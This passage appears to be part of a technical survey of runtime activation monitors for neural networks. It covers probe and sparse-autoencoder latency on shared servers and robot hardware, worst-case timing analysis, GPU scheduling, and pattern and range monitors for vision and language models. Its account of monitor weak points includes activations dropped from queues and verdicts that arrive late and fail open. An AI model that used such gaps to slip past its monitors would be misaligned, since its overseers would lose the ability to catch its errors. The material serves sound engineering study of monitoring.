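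On a shared server, a time limit for one probe affects everyone, because the whole batch waits for that probe's result. The example configuration for *Undercurrent* sets a limit of 250 ms. A wait that long would delay the next token for everyone in the batch by more than 16 times the 15 ms that MLPerf's interactive variant allows. The library warns operators about this and recommends asynchronous monitoring, or inline probes without a time limit, when many requests share a server. In vLLM, even an inline probe cannot stop an answer immediately. The engine finishes planning a step before it checks for cancelled requests, so at least one more token usually follows.

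An asynchronous monitor takes activations from a queue while the model continues. If the monitor is too slow, the queue fills up, and the operator must drop the oldest activations, drop the newest or make the model wait. The developer tested all three policies with a deliberately slow probe, which needed 100 ms per activation, about twice as long as GPT-2 took per token. Under either dropping policy, the median answer took about 2.7 seconds, no longer than without a probe, but the probe missed about half of the 1,008 activations. When the model had to wait, the probe missed none and the answer took 6 seconds. A safety monitor that drops activations may fail to check the part of the answer that contains the evidence.

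The connection between GPU and CPU can fill up in the same way. DMI-Lib slowed vLLM by about 6 percent on average under moderate load on an H100, but its background copying works only while the connection can carry the data. When Yu and colleagues captured 325 kinds of internal values during prefill, including full attention tables, the model took about seven to eight times as long as normal, and a larger buffer only delayed the slowdown. Skipping some requests reduced the added time from 692 to 56 percent. Yu and colleagues do not say whether this test used the H100 or the RTX 4090.

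Zhang and colleagues avoid both the wait and the queue by keeping the whole decision on the GPU. After each pass, one operation scores the entire batch and applies the rules. If a rule requires stopping an answer, the GPU forces the token that marks its end. This keeps at least 96.4 percent of normal throughput on Qwen3-4B and Gemma-3-4B, and 98.6 to 99.4 percent on Qwen3 models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, where each pass takes longer but the extra work is the same.

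Throughput doesn't reflect one large delay, however. Their system holds back the answer until the model has finished it, so that a late refusal can still withhold all of it. A user who would normally see the first words within a second or two has to wait for the full answer, which takes 16 seconds in the earlier example of a 200-token answer. The design would also let the server release each token as soon as the monitor has checked it, but then a refusal could not take back what the user had already read.

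### When the monitor is itself large

The monitors discussed so far have been small, and the difficulty was fetching their input. An SAE adds substantial delay of its own. Blum and colleagues found in tests on A100s that an SAE on one layer increased the average time between tokens by 2.6 to 9.1 percent, depending on the model. SAEs on five layers increased it by 13.5 to 42.8 percent.

SAEs reduce a server's throughput partly by occupying memory, and in one test this had a larger effect than their computation. A server keeps the attention data of earlier tokens in a key-value cache, and the size of this cache limits how many requests it can handle at once. Blum and colleagues ran five SAEs for Llama-3.1-70B across four A100s, where they took up 11.5 gigabytes on each GPU. In a test with long prompts and answers, stopping the SAEs' computation raised the rate of completed requests by 12 percent.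 Giving their memory back to the cache then raised the rate by a further 20 percent, as the number of requests running at once grew from about 35 to 50.

On a robot that runs one model for one user, reading the weights is the more pressing problem. Consider an SAE with 16,384 features for a model of width 2,304. A monitor needs only the encoder, the half that turns activations into features. At 2 bytes per weight, its size is

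16,384 × 2,304 × 2 bytes ≈ 75.5 megabytes.

NVIDIA lists the memory bandwidth of the Jetson Orin NX, a small robot computer, as 102.4 gigabytes per second, so reading the SAE encoder's weights once takes at least 0.74 ms. A linear probe on the same layer has 4.6 kilobytes of weights, which take 45 nanoseconds to read, far less than the time needed to launch the operation. An H100 can read 3.35 terabytes per second, according to *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* (2026), and would read the encoder in 0.023 ms. An overhead measured on such a GPU is therefore a poor predictor of the same SAE's overhead on a robot.

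These times are lower limits. The same paper calculated that an H100 needs at least 3.93 ms to read the data for one decode step of Qwen-2.5-7B, but the step took 14.83 ms. Whether 0.74 ms matters depends on the model. It is less than half a percent of the 200 ms that the compact robot policy CT-VAM needs for each action chunk on an Orin NX. For a language model that writes one token at a time, the delay recurs at every token. Running an SAE on each of the 26 layers of Google's Gemma 2 2B would take at least 19 ms per token, longer than the 13 ms needed to read the model's own 4-bit weights.

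Most of this reading is avoidable if the engineer knows in advance which features matter. Each feature has its own weights in the encoder, so a monitor can load only the weights it needs. The SAE on Gemma-3-4B that Zhang and colleagues tested has 262,144 features, but their rules use only 15, and the GPU computes only those. In the Orin NX example, the weights for 15 features take up 69 kilobytes, which the module can read in less than a microsecond. This works for SAEs that determine separately whether each feature is active, but not for the common TopK type, which has to compute every feature to select the strongest. Where it works, the monitor amounts to 15 linear probes whose weights come from the SAE's dictionary.

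## The argument that only a worst-case bound counts

The overheads in the previous two sections are averages, medians or percentiles. Real-time and vehicle-safety engineers consider these the wrong kind of evidence, however accurate they are. A car passes a particular pedestrian once, and if the monitor's verdict on that frame comes too late, an average time of a tenth of a millisecond doesn't help. *FALCON*, the camera-perception system introduced earlier, is therefore meant to give an answer before the deadline on every frame, including the worst one.

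How much a rare late frame matters depends partly on whether delays coincide with danger. If delays occur at random, the average harm is small. FALCON's developers estimate that late frames would reduce the share of pedestrian-occupied space that their system recognises by only 0.003 percentage points, but they assume that delays are unrelated to the scene. One of their tests on a shared A100 GPU supports this assumption, because the running time of SparseOcc, a model whose workload depends on the scene, had almost no correlation with the number of objects in view. But a cascaded monitor can itself link delays to danger, because it runs its slow second stage only on suspicious inputs and so takes longest when something may be wrong.

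### What the safety standards ask for

*FALCON* interprets ISO 26262, the general functional-safety standard for road vehicles, as requiring evidence that the worst-case execution time (WCET) fits the deadline. Under this interpretation, an average execution time is not an acceptable substitute.

A newer document, ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800, 2024), covers safety-related systems that use AI in mass-produced road vehicles other than mopeds. It addresses the risk that inadequate AI outputs make a vehicle behave dangerously, and it describes properties of AI systems that a manufacturer can use to argue that no unreasonable risk remains. ISO says the document focuses on machine learning in general and not on the details of methods such as deep neural networks, so it is unlikely to set a specific time limit for activation monitors. Manufacturers probably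 have to derive one from the safety requirements of their own vehicle. An August 2024 draft included a clause on architectural and development measures, where a runtime monitor would naturally belong. ISO has listed the document as due for revision since February 2026.

Medical devices face similar demands. Swami (2026), in *When Correct Outputs Aren't Enough*, notes that the software standard IEC 62304 and draft guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration already call for timing tests under foreseeable conditions of use. Swami argues that, in practice, certification tests focus on accuracy and rarely measure timing under load.

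### Calculating a bound

An engineer can run a program many times and record the slowest run, or analyse the program and the hardware and calculate a limit that no run can exceed. Only the calculation gives a true worst-case execution time (WCET), because a future run may be slower than any recorded so far.

For a fixed sequence of operations on predictable hardware, the calculation is simple: count the clock cycles and divide by the clock frequency. For a chain of hardware stages, FALCON's developers write

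T_wcet = T_host + Σ C_s / f_s + T_dma,

where C_s is the number of cycles that stage s needs and f_s is its clock frequency. T_host is the time the ordinary processor takes to organise the work, and T_dma is the time for moving data. The formula requires C_s to be the same for every input. A network that processes every part of a fixed-size image meets this condition, but one that skips empty regions does not. A linear probe also meets it, since it always performs the same number of multiplications.

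The hardware has to be predictable too. Most processors keep copies of recently used data in a cache. Reading a number takes a few cycles if the cache holds it and many more if it doesn't, so the time depends on what ran before. Patmos is a research processor designed to make worst-case timing easier to analyze. *Designing Neural Networks for Real-Time Systems* (2020) uses it to guarantee that the neural controller of a small racing car, which needs a command every 100 ms, finishes within 82.83 ms. The guarantee depends on fixed-point arithmetic, because with floating-point numbers the analysis became too inaccurate to show that the controller would meet its deadline.

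*ALADIN* (Baldi, Casini and Biondi, 2026) presents a method for bounding how long each layer of a quantized network takes to run on small AI chips. These chips have scratchpad memory, which holds only what the software puts there, so each number's location is known. The method first records how many operations and how much memory each layer needs at its chosen precision. It then splits the layers into pieces that fit into the fast memory and calculates the bounds. Baldi and colleagues tested it with MobileNetV1, a compact image-recognition network, on a cycle-accurate simulator of the eight-core GAP8 chip, but did not compare the bounds with timings measured on a physical chip.

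Their results show that using fewer bits may not help a model meet a deadline. In the first layers, 4-bit operations took about as many cycles as 8-bit ones, because the chip had to unpack the 4-bit numbers first. The developers also tried replacing multiplications with a table of stored products. A 2-bit table is much smaller than a 4-bit one, but it wasn't clearly faster, because the cores kept needing to read the same small area of memory at once. Some layers also gained nothing from more than four cores unless the chip had more memory.

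### How far the slowest frame is from the median

The tail ratio is the slowest run time divided by the median run time. FALCON measured it over 100,000 frames with ResNet-50, a standard image-recognition network. Every run used the same input, so all the variation came from the hardware and its software.

| Hardware | Number format | Slowest frame ÷ median |
|---|---|---:|
| Kria KR260, embedded FPGA | INT8 | up to 1.5 |
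| RTX 4090, consumer GPU, otherwise idle | 16-bit | 2.75 |
| Jetson Orin NX, robot computer, worst run | INT8 | 4.4 |
| L4, data-centre GPU, worst run | 16-bit | 23.6 |

The comparison favours the FPGA because it was running nothing else, while the L4 was part of a shared cluster, although no other job was using that GPU. The developers acknowledge that a GPU configured for real-time work would make a fairer comparison. The Orin's ratio varied between 1.1 and 4.4 depending on the power mode and the run, so one good trace is little evidence that the next will be good. The Orin's slowest time kept rising as the developers recorded more frames.

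When other programs competed for the KR260's processor, the tail ratio rose from about 1.05 to 1.78. Giving the inference program real-time priority, a common remedy, raised it further, to between 3.6 and 4.1. Reserving processor cores for the program brought it down to 1.08.

A system can have a low tail ratio and still be slow. FALCON's perception network, FlashOcc, took a median of 33.5 ms on a shared A100, and the slowest of 2,000 frames took 57.5 ms. The full system on the KR260 takes about 1.3 seconds. The GPU would have met a 100 ms deadline on every frame in the test, while the KR260 would miss it every time despite being more predictable. The GPU result isn't guaranteed, and 2,000 frames are too few to reveal rare delays, but a worst-case bound is useful only if it is shorter than the deadline.

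### Contention for shared memory

The developers calculated a bound for only 11.6 ms of the 1.3 seconds, less than 1 percent. The bound covers two operations that they built as dedicated circuits. One projects image features onto a map of the car's surroundings and takes about 0.93 million cycles, or 4.7 ms at 200 MHz. The other resizes an intermediate result and runs twice per frame, taking 3.44 ms each time.

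These figures leave out the time for reading data from the board's main memory. In practice, the projection took a median of 52.5 ms. When the developers kept three processor cores busy with memory traffic, the median rose to 65.1 ms and the slowest of 2,000 frames took 88.7 ms. The circuit still performed the same number of steps, but its data took longer to arrive. The calculated bound of 4.7 ms is correct for the computation alone, but the slowest frame took about 19 times as long.

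Activation monitors have the same problem. They read numbers that another program has just written to memory, on a computer where cameras, planning software and the model itself share the same connection to memory. A monitor that runs on the CPU must also compete for processor time. Swami measured these effects on a Jetson Orin Nano Super, a small computer for robots, by running an image classifier on the GPU and on the CPU under heavy background load. On the GPU, the 99th-percentile latency was 10.9 ms, almost the same as without load. On the CPU, it was 165.1 ms, and the mean rose from 14.5 to 104 ms. The classifier's outputs stayed stable in both cases, so an accuracy test would not have revealed the slowdown.

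Swami attributes the difference mainly to the GPU's protected access to memory, but the results suggest that competition for the CPU mattered more. Loading the CPU to 75 percent alone raised the mean to 73.7 ms, and memory, disk and Bluetooth activity added the remaining 30 ms. Under either explanation, moving a monitor to the CPU to leave the GPU free for the model could make the monitor's verdicts much less likely to arrive on time.

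### A watchdog for late results

FALCON's full system cannot meet a 100 ms deadline, so its developers ran their deadline tests on a stand-in that runs ResNet-50 six times per frame. The results reported earlier, with a median of 95.5 ms and 0.07 percent of frames late, come from this stand-in. They show how steadily the board runs under constant work, not that the perception system is fast enough. In three runs of 100,000 frames each, the slowest frame took 124 ms, 133 ms and 169 ms, so no single run would have revealed the upper limit on frame time.

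The developers then repeated the test with the watchdog switched on. When a result is late, the watchdog publishes the previous map of the surroundings, shifted to account for the car's movement. All 300,000 frames produced an output within 110.2 ms. The watchdog was up to 10.2 ms late because its timer is an ordinary program thread, which the operating system does not always wake promptly. In one run, 88 frames missed the deadline, but 20 of them finished while the watchdog was still waking up. A hardware timer would remove this delay, but the developers have not built one. Setting the existing timer 10 ms earlier would not work for this workload because it would discard most results just before they were ready.

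A watchdog guarantees an output, but that output may not be useful. The shifted map cannot show a pedestrian who first came into view during the missed frame. Even in fresh maps, the board correctly labels only 14.8 percent of the space that pedestrians occupy, which is a far larger weakness for a braking system than one late frame in a thousand.

Choosing a fallback is harder for a monitor. Repeating the last verdict usually means repeating "no alarm", so the system fails open for that frame. Treating every late verdict as an alarm is safer but may cause many unnecessary interventions. At ten frames a second, a miss rate of 0.07 percent produces about 25 late verdicts an hour. In a run after earlier activity on the board, FALCON missed 0.67 percent of deadlines, which would mean about 240 late verdicts an hour. A monitor with more spare time would miss fewer deadlines, so the designer needs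 to leave a margin as well as install a watchdog.

### When the monitor shares a processor

Even a correct WCET for the monitor doesn't tell an engineer when its verdict will arrive, because other tasks may run first. Response-time analysis calculates this for a processor on which an urgent task can interrupt, or preempt, a less urgent one. In the worst case for fixed priorities, all tasks become ready at the same moment. The response time R of a task is then the smallest solution of

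R = C + Σ ⌈R / T_j⌉ C_j,

where C is the task's own WCET, and the sum runs over all tasks with higher priority. Task j needs C_j and starts every T_j. The brackets mean rounding up, so that the formula counts every start of task j before the monitor finishes.

Suppose a robot has one processor and three tasks. Control needs 2 ms every 10 ms and has the highest priority. Perception needs 55 ms every 100 ms. The monitor comes last, has to finish before the next perception run begins, and needs 8 ms. R appears on both sides of the equation, so the engineer starts with a low estimate and repeats the calculation until the result stops changing:

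- One run of each task takes 8 + 55 + 2 = 65 ms.
- Control starts 7 times in 65 ms, which gives 8 + 55 + 14 = 77 ms.
- Control starts 8 times in 77 ms, which gives 8 + 55 + 16 = 79 ms.
- Control still starts 8 times in 79 ms, so the answer is 79 ms.

An 8 ms monitor can thus take 79 ms to produce a result. Most of that time is unavoidable, because the monitor needs activations from perception, which finishes at 69 ms. A 25 ms monitor finishes exactly at the 100 ms deadline, and anything longer misses it, because control uses 20 ms of every 100 and perception uses 55.

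The example ignores the time for switching between tasks, so in practice a 25 ms monitor would be late too. Planning around an average is unsafe because a monitor that usually takes 10 ms and occasionally takes 26 ms would appear to leave 15 ms to spare, but would sometimes be late.

### Why GPUs don't fit the calculation

The formula assumes that control can interrupt perception at any moment. Without preemption, a control task that became ready just after perception had started would wait 55 ms and miss at least five deadlines in a row. Engineers account for this by adding a blocking term B, the longest time for which less urgent work can hold the processor:

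R = C + B + Σ ⌈R / T_j⌉ C_j.

On a GPU, B is hard to determine. A GPU divides each kernel into blocks, and once a block has started, it normally runs to the end, even if more urgent work is waiting. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *UrgenGo*, found that individual kernels usually take less than 0.1 ms on an RTX 3070 Ti, so each wait is short. But a neural network launches many kernels (one object detector launches 323), and any of them may have to wait. The GPU also has only six priority levels, which do not prevent tasks from competing for cache and memory. When this detector shared the GPU with another detector, its 95th-percentile latency rose by 30 percent despite its higher priority. The GPU's drivers are closed-source, so outsiders cannot derive a bound from the scheduling rules.

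UrgenGo reduces the number of late results without changing the drivers or the applications. It intercepts each kernel launch and estimates the task's spare time, which is the time until its deadline minus the time its remaining work will take. Tasks with little spare time get the highest GPU priority, and the system briefly delays kernels from other tasks. Zhu and colleagues tested it with driving software on a self-driving bus's computer, which has an RTX 3070 Ti. Most tasks had a deadline of 120 ms, and some had 60 ms.

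On recorded sensor data, UrgenGo missed 61 percent fewer deadlines than PAAM, an earlier fixed-priority scheduler, when data arrived at 90 percent of the normal rate, and 54 percent fewer at the normal rate. In a two-hour live test, it missed 48 percent fewer. On a Jetson AGX Orin, an embedded computer, UrgenGo missed 7.8 percent of deadlines, compared with 20.1 percent for PAAM and 29.9 percent for NVIDIA's standard scheduling.

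Even after the 61 percent reduction, UrgenGo missed 3.8 percent of deadlines, which rules it out for a hard deadline. Zhu and colleagues don't aim for a guarantee, because they consider it unrealistic for driving software with irregular sensor timing. If a chain of tasks has no spare time left, UrgenGo abandons the tasks that have not yet started, so a monitor at the end of the chain would never examine the frames on which perception was slowest.

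### Taking the CPU out of the loop

Some of the longest delays begin on the CPU, which normally has to detect each new frame, launch the GPU's work and wait for the result. Sinha, Choudhury and colleagues (2026), in *GPU-resident Execution for Timing-predictable Sensor Processing Systems*, measured such delays on a workstation with an RTX A6000. They reserved a CPU core for launching a small image classifier and ran memory- and disk-intensive programs on the other cores. The median run took 0.83 ms, but the slowest of 50,000 took about 98 ms, more than 100 times as long.

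Their alternative, developed at NVIDIA, launches a single CUDA graph containing a loop in which the GPU checks for a new frame, processes it and writes the output without involving the CPU. Under the same background load, the gap between the fastest and slowest runs was at most 0.086 ms for each of five classifiers. In a complete camera-to-display system on an IGX Orin computer with an RTX 6000 Ada GPU, the gap between the fastest and slowest frames shrank from 4.83 to 0.66 ms, and the worst delay fell from 18.8 to 13.4 ms.

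On an IGX Thor, an embedded platform, a CPU that constantly checked for results performed about as well as the GPU-resident loop on a small workload, but the checking occupied a core. The GPU-resident loop did better with larger neural networks.

An activation monitor could run inside such a loop if it consists entirely of GPU operations, like the captures that OrigaMI and DMI-Lib build into the graph. Sinha and colleagues did not test a monitor or calculate a WCET. Their method removes one source of delay but doesn't control competition for the GPU's cache and memory bandwidth. It also requires fixed clock speeds and a reserved share of the GPU for each loop.

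### A monitor that met every deadline for two hours

Inexpensive hardware can meet monitoring deadlines. *SENTIL* (Quansah and Bonnah, 2026) describes a monitor installed on a Raspberry Pi 4, a computer costing about $55, in the boot of a self-driving car. The monitor checked 60 safety rules, on things such as lane position, following distance and the probability of a collision. It checked them 85 times a second, which allowed 11.76 ms per round. During a two-hour drive of 87 km, it completed 612,000 rounds without missing a deadline. The median round took 9.44 ms and the slowest took 11.09 ms.

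SENTIL reads speeds, positions, detected objects and control commands, not a model's internal states. These inputs amount to far less data than a network's activations, and SENTIL does not need to capture anything from inside a model. It therefore shows what a small processor can do after the capture problem is solved.

The 11.09 ms figure is also an observation, not a bound. Even if every round were independent, zero misses in 612,000 would be compatible, at 95 percent confidence, with a true miss rate of about one in 200,000. At 85 rounds a second, that is one miss every 40 minutes.

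SENTIL's design makes its worst case longer than its typical case. To check that a distance stayed above a limit, it needs the lowest reading in a recent window of time. It keeps a list of readings that could still become the lowest, and when a new reading arrives, it deletes all larger ones. Each reading enters and leaves the list only once, so the average work per reading is small and constant. But a single very low reading can force the program to clear the whole list at once. Quansah and Bonnah state that the number of operations does not depend on the signal's values, which is true of the average but not of an individual round. A sudden drop in the distance to another car would cause the longest update just when a quick answer is most needed. The effect was evidently too small to cause a missed deadline on this drive, but a worst-case execution time (WCET) analysis would have to allow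 for it in every rule at once.

### No published bound for an activation monitor

There appears to be no published WCET analysis of a monitor that reads activations. The closest work bounds the execution time of the network itself, as on Patmos and GAP8, or measures monitors that read other signals. Part of the analysis should be easy, because a linear probe has a fixed number of operations, as do some simpler checks, such as comparing neuron on-off patterns. *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns* (2018) tried that check on a system that detects the car ahead.

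The delays around the probe are harder to bound than the probe's own arithmetic. A complete analysis would have to bound the time to copy the activations out of the model, the wait for shared memory and any delay from other tasks on the same processor. FALCON's projection circuit shows how misleading a bound on the arithmetic alone would be. On a GPU with closed-source drivers, an outside engineer may be unable to finish the analysis, and would have to choose more predictable hardware or rely on measurements, spare time in the schedule and a watchdog.

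## Monitors built to run in a fixed number of steps

The monitors that best suit worst-case analysis come from research on vehicle cameras. They compare a network's activations with a record from training. An engineer can count the steps in this comparison in advance, but the count doesn't include the delays that response-time analysis adds.

### Recording on-off patterns

Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka described the on-off pattern monitor in *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns* in 2018. They build it after training the network:

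1. They choose a layer near the output, where neurons tend to represent high-level features. If the layer is large, they keep only the neurons with the most influence on the class in question. The measure of influence is the derivative ∂n_c/∂n_i, where n_c is the output for class c and n_i is the neuron. In the last layer before a linear output, this is simply the weight that connects the two.
2. They run the training images through the network again and write 1 for each neuron above zero and 0 for the rest. Each class gets its own set of patterns, which leaves out images that the network misclassified.
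3. They store each set in a binary decision diagram (BDD). Every node in the diagram tests one neuron and has one exit for "on" and one for "off", and every path ends in "stored" or "not stored". Patterns that continue in the same way share nodes, which saves memory.
4. They add all patterns within a chosen Hamming distance γ of a stored one. The Hamming distance is the number of neurons in which two patterns differ.
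5. At run time, the monitor follows the new image's pattern through the diagram for the predicted class. If the path ends in "not stored", it raises a warning.

No path through a binary decision diagram (BDD) tests a neuron twice, so a query takes at most one step per monitored neuron, however many patterns the diagram stores. Memory use is harder to predict because the diagram's size depends on the patterns and the order of the tests. In practice, BDDs can handle about 200 neurons.

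Suppose a layer has four neurons, and the training images of cars produced the patterns 1010 and 1011. With γ = 1, the enlarged set has eight patterns:

1010, 1011, 0010, 0011, 1110, 1111, 1000, 1001.

The pattern 0010 passes because it differs from 1010 only in the first neuron. The pattern 0101 differs from 1010 in four neurons and from 1011 in three, so the monitor raises a warning. If the diagram tests the neurons from left to right, it rejects 0101 in two steps, since no pattern in the set begins with 01. The longest query takes three steps, because the fourth neuron never affects the result, and a worst-case analysis would use this longest path.

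### What enlarging the set costs

With a larger γ, the monitor gives fewer unnecessary warnings but misses more errors. In the four-neuron example, 14 of the 16 possible patterns pass at γ = 2, and all of them pass at γ = 3. Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka choose γ with labelled validation images, increasing it until a warning is likely to mean a misclassification.

They tested the method on handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset, monitoring 40 neurons, and on stop signs from a German traffic-sign dataset, monitoring 21. The paper gives only percentages, so the counts below assume 10,000 digit images and 240 images for the stop-sign monitor. These totals reproduce the published percentages almost exactly.

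| Images | γ | Warnings | On misclassified images | On correctly classified images |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Digits | 0 | 766 | 82 | 684 |
| Digits | 1 | 201 | 44 | 157 |
| Digits | 2 | 60 | 19 | 41 |
| Stop signs | 0 | 79 | 8 | 71 |
| Stop signs | 1 | 36 | 7 | 29 |
| Stop signs | 2 | 17 | 7 | 10 |
| Stop signs | 3 | 11 | 6 | 5 |

The digit network misclassified 119 images. Raising γ from 0 to 2 removed 94 percent of the unnecessary warnings, but the share of errors the monitor caught fell from 69 to 16 percent. The stop-sign monitor still caught six of the eight errors it had originally detected, while unnecessary warnings fell from 71 to 5, but eight errors are too few to show that this would hold elsewhere. Both networks were small, and the results are now mainly of historical interest. The paper gives no warning rates for its test on the system that detects the car ahead.

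Enlargement can also make a monitor useless. An early design of *TERMon*, the FPGA monitor mentioned earlier, reduced each inference to a 24-bit pattern and compared it with five stored ones. To keep false alarms low, it had to accept any pattern within 10 bits of a stored one, so a single stored pattern covered 27.1 percent of all possible patterns. The developers abandoned this design because no distance gave useful separation.

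The tutorial by Cheng and colleagues describes a later variant that stores the patterns in a plain table instead of a BDD. A GPU compares the new pattern with every row in parallel. This avoids the BDD's practical limit on the number of neurons, but the work grows with the number of stored patterns.

### Counting comparisons in a range monitor

A range monitor is the min-max box described earlier, with a lower limit L_j and an upper limit U_j for each neuron j. Two groups, one of which published *Outside the Box* (2019), arrived at the idea independently. The monitor raises a warning if any neuron's value v_j satisfies

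v_j < L_j or v_j > U_j.

This takes at most 2d comparisons for d neurons, or 2,048 for a layer of 1,024 neurons. *Prioritizing Corners in OoD Detectors via Symbolic String Manipulation* (2022) also describes the time as linear in the number of monitored neurons.

A single box can include large regions that no training image reached. Developers can reduce this problem by sorting the training activations into k clusters and giving each its own box, which raises the maximum to 2dk comparisons. Wu, He and colleagues (2024), in *BAM*, did this for Faster R-CNN, a network that locates and classifies objects in images. They used up to 8,000 boxes per class and 1,024 neurons, so checking one detected object can take

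2 × 1,024 × 8,000 ≈ 16.4 million comparisons.

On an RTX A4000, a workstation GPU, the monitor raised the average inference time on the KITTI driving dataset from 40.8 to 41.1 ms. The monitor would probably take longer on an embedded computer. The limits of 8,000 boxes take up 65.5 megabytes at 32 bits each, and a Jetson Orin NX would need at least 0.64 ms to read them. The monitor runs once for each detected object, so the number of checks also depends on the scene. Faster R-CNN considers 1,000 candidate regions per image, so a worst-case bound would have to allow for 1,000 checks unless the designer sets a lower maximum.

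Wu and colleagues widened the boxes until they accepted 95 percent of familiar objects. The monitor then accepted fewer unfamiliar objects than VOS, a method that requires retraining the network, in 16 of 18 comparisons. But with five cars in view at ten frames per second, rejecting the other 5 percent of familiar objects would cause an average of 2.5 false alarms per second. *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (2026) extends range monitors to convolutional layers and measures distance from the boxes, so a designer can set the threshold without rebuilding the boxes.

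### Widening the ranges in advance

Training images are only a sample of what a camera will see, and a slight change in lighting can push a neuron just outside its recorded range. *Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns* (Cheng, 2020) reports that this caused too many false alarms on a laboratory race track. Cheng therefore records an interval for each training image instead of a single value. The interval covers every value the neuron could take if each number at an earlier layer, or in the image, changed by at most Δ.

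Suppose a neuron computes ReLU(2x₁ − 3x₂), a training image gives x₁ = 5 and x₂ = 2, and Δ is 0.1. An ordinary monitor would record the value 4. The robust version combines the smallest x₁ with the largest x₂, and then the reverse:

lowest value: 2 × 4.9 − 3 × 2.1 = 3.5

highest value: 2 × 5.1 − 3 × 1.9 = 4.5

The stored range must therefore include everything from 3.5 to 4.5. The same calculation continues layer by layer up to the monitored one. In an on-off monitor, a neuron whose interval extends to both sides of the threshold may be on or off. This extra work happens before deployment, so a range check still needs at most 2d comparisons.

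Cheng proves that the monitor never raises a warning for an input whose values at the chosen layer all lie within Δ of those of some training input. The proof doesn't show that the network handles such an input correctly, or that the monitor will raise a warning for an input further away. It also doesn't cover a change in lighting that shifts some values by more than Δ. A larger Δ would cover more such changes, but the wider ranges would also let more abnormal inputs through. The calculated intervals can also be wider than necessary, because the method ignores that some neurons' values tend to rise and fall together.

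On the race track, where the network plotted a path from camera images, the robust construction reduced false alarms from 0.62 to 0.125 percent of frames, or from 223 to 45 an hour at ten frames a second. Cheng reports that the monitor detected darkness, a construction site and ice on the track about as often as before, but gives no detection rates. Some other monitors in the experiment had no false alarms but also rarely raised a warning.

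### Familiar inputs and missed objects

Because these monitors detect unfamiliar inputs rather than errors, they can miss many mistakes. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, tested a range monitor on YOLOv5-n, a small network that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. They recorded only activations from correct detections. The network made errors on 20.2 percent of 2,212 synthetic images. The monitor caught about a fifth of these errors, but it also rejected 6.6 percent of all images even though the network had handled them correctly.

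On deliberately corrupted images, the monitor's success depended on the type of corruption. It caught 34 percent of the errors in the most strongly brightened images but did much worse on noisy ones. Under the heaviest random noise, the network failed on 81.6 percent of images, and the monitor caught only about 6 percent of those failures. A simpler check based on image properties such as brightness and saturation caught all of them, but only because it rejected every image at that noise level.

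One reason for the missed errors may be that the range monitor examines the activations behind each detected object. If the network misses the runway entirely, there may be nothing to examine. *TRIM* (2026), which monitors object detection in lidar data, raises the same problem for monitors based on confidence scores.

### Larger models

Results from small image networks may not carry over to large language models. The residual stream of Llama-3.3-70B has 8,192 entries per token, about 40 times as many as a BDD can handle. These entries are also not the output of a ReLU, so zero is not a natural boundary between on and off, although a designer could use each entry's average as the boundary. A language model chooses among many thousands of tokens, so keeping a separate record for every output is impractical.

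Range monitors raise more false alarms as the number of entries grows. Suppose each entry leaves its range on one normal input in 10,000, independently of the others. A monitor with 40 entries raises a false alarm on 0.4 percent of normal inputs, while one with 8,192 entries does so on 56 percent. Real activations are not independent, so the increase would probably be smaller. A designer can reduce false alarms by allowing a few violations before the monitor raises an alarm, as in one method from the tutorial by Cheng and colleagues, but the monitor is then more likely to miss a problem that affects only a few entries.

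*LoRA-BAM* (2025) applies range monitors to fine-tuned language models and filters out questions beyond the model's competence. It monitors only the LoRA layers, which are small sets of weights that developers add for fine-tuning.

### Hardware implementations

*TERMon* implements a range monitor as a circuit on a PYNQ-Z2, a small FPGA board. It reduces each inference to eight numbers, of which two describe the input, three the activations and three the output. One of the activation numbers is the share of zeros in the first convolutional layer. The circuit compares all eight numbers with their thresholds in parallel, then checks the results against the stored ranges for all ten classes at once. This takes two clock cycles of 7.32 nanoseconds each, or about 15 nanoseconds in total, for every input. The circuit uses about 7 percent of the chip's logic.

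The 15 nanoseconds cover only the time after the eight numbers reach the circuit. The board's ARM processor runs the network and calculates the numbers, and the developers don't report how long this takes. Their design would allow dedicated circuits to calculate the numbers as the activations arrive, but they have not built these circuits. Until they do, the time from activation to result has no fixed limit.

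The monitor is best at detecting damaged weights. The developers flipped random bits in the 32-bit weights of a small image classifier and tested 18 damaged versions. Ten versions lost at least 49 percentage points of accuracy, and the monitor flagged between 66.5 and 100 percent of their inferences. It flagged the eight harmless versions about as often as the undamaged network, roughly 1 percent of the time. But it flagged only 13.6 percent of unfamiliar images, which were photographs of house numbers shown to a network trained on animals and vehicles. The range check doesn't seem to be the main reason for this low rate, because a more elaborate detector with 232 numbers flagged only 5.4 percent.

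Damaged weights affect every later inference, so the monitor can wait for repeated flags before raising an alarm. If it raises an alarm when four of the last six inferences are flagged, the developers calculate that it would raise one false alarm per 9.2 million inferences, or about one every 11 days at ten inferences a second. It would still have a 93.6 percent chance of detecting the least visible of the harmful faults within twelve inferences. The calculation assumes that flags on successive inferences are independent, but consecutive frames on a vehicle are similar, so false alarms would probably cluster and occur more often.

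An FPGA can also keep timing constant for larger computations. *Optimizing Transformer Neural Network for Real-Time Outlier Detection on FPGAs* (2026) reports that its models had a constant latency on an FPGA, while their running time varied over 10,000 runs on an Intel i7-8750H processor and a GTX 1050 Ti GPU. These models look for outliers in data and do not monitor another network.

There seem to be no published latency measurements for pattern or range monitors on embedded GPUs or microcontrollers. The comparisons for a single box should not take long. A 100 MHz microcontroller that needed ten cycles per comparison would finish all 2,048 comparisons for a 1,024-neuron layer in about 0.2 ms after receiving the activations.

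## Whether a robot's monitor should read the policy's internal features

The monitors in the previous section flag scenes unlike the training data, but a robot can also fail in a familiar scene. In one common failure, the gripper misses the object but the arm still moves to where it should put the object down. Researchers disagree about what a monitor should read to detect this. *SAFE* (2025), by Gu, Ju and colleagues, reads the policy's activations, which robotics papers usually call internal features. In *ActProbe* (2026), Huang, Li and colleagues monitor only the movements that the policy outputs. They argue that internal features mix the appearance of the scene with the robot's behaviour, so a monitor trained on them works poorly on new tasks. Other researchers use a separate vision-language model to monitor the camera images.

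### How much time a fast policy leaves

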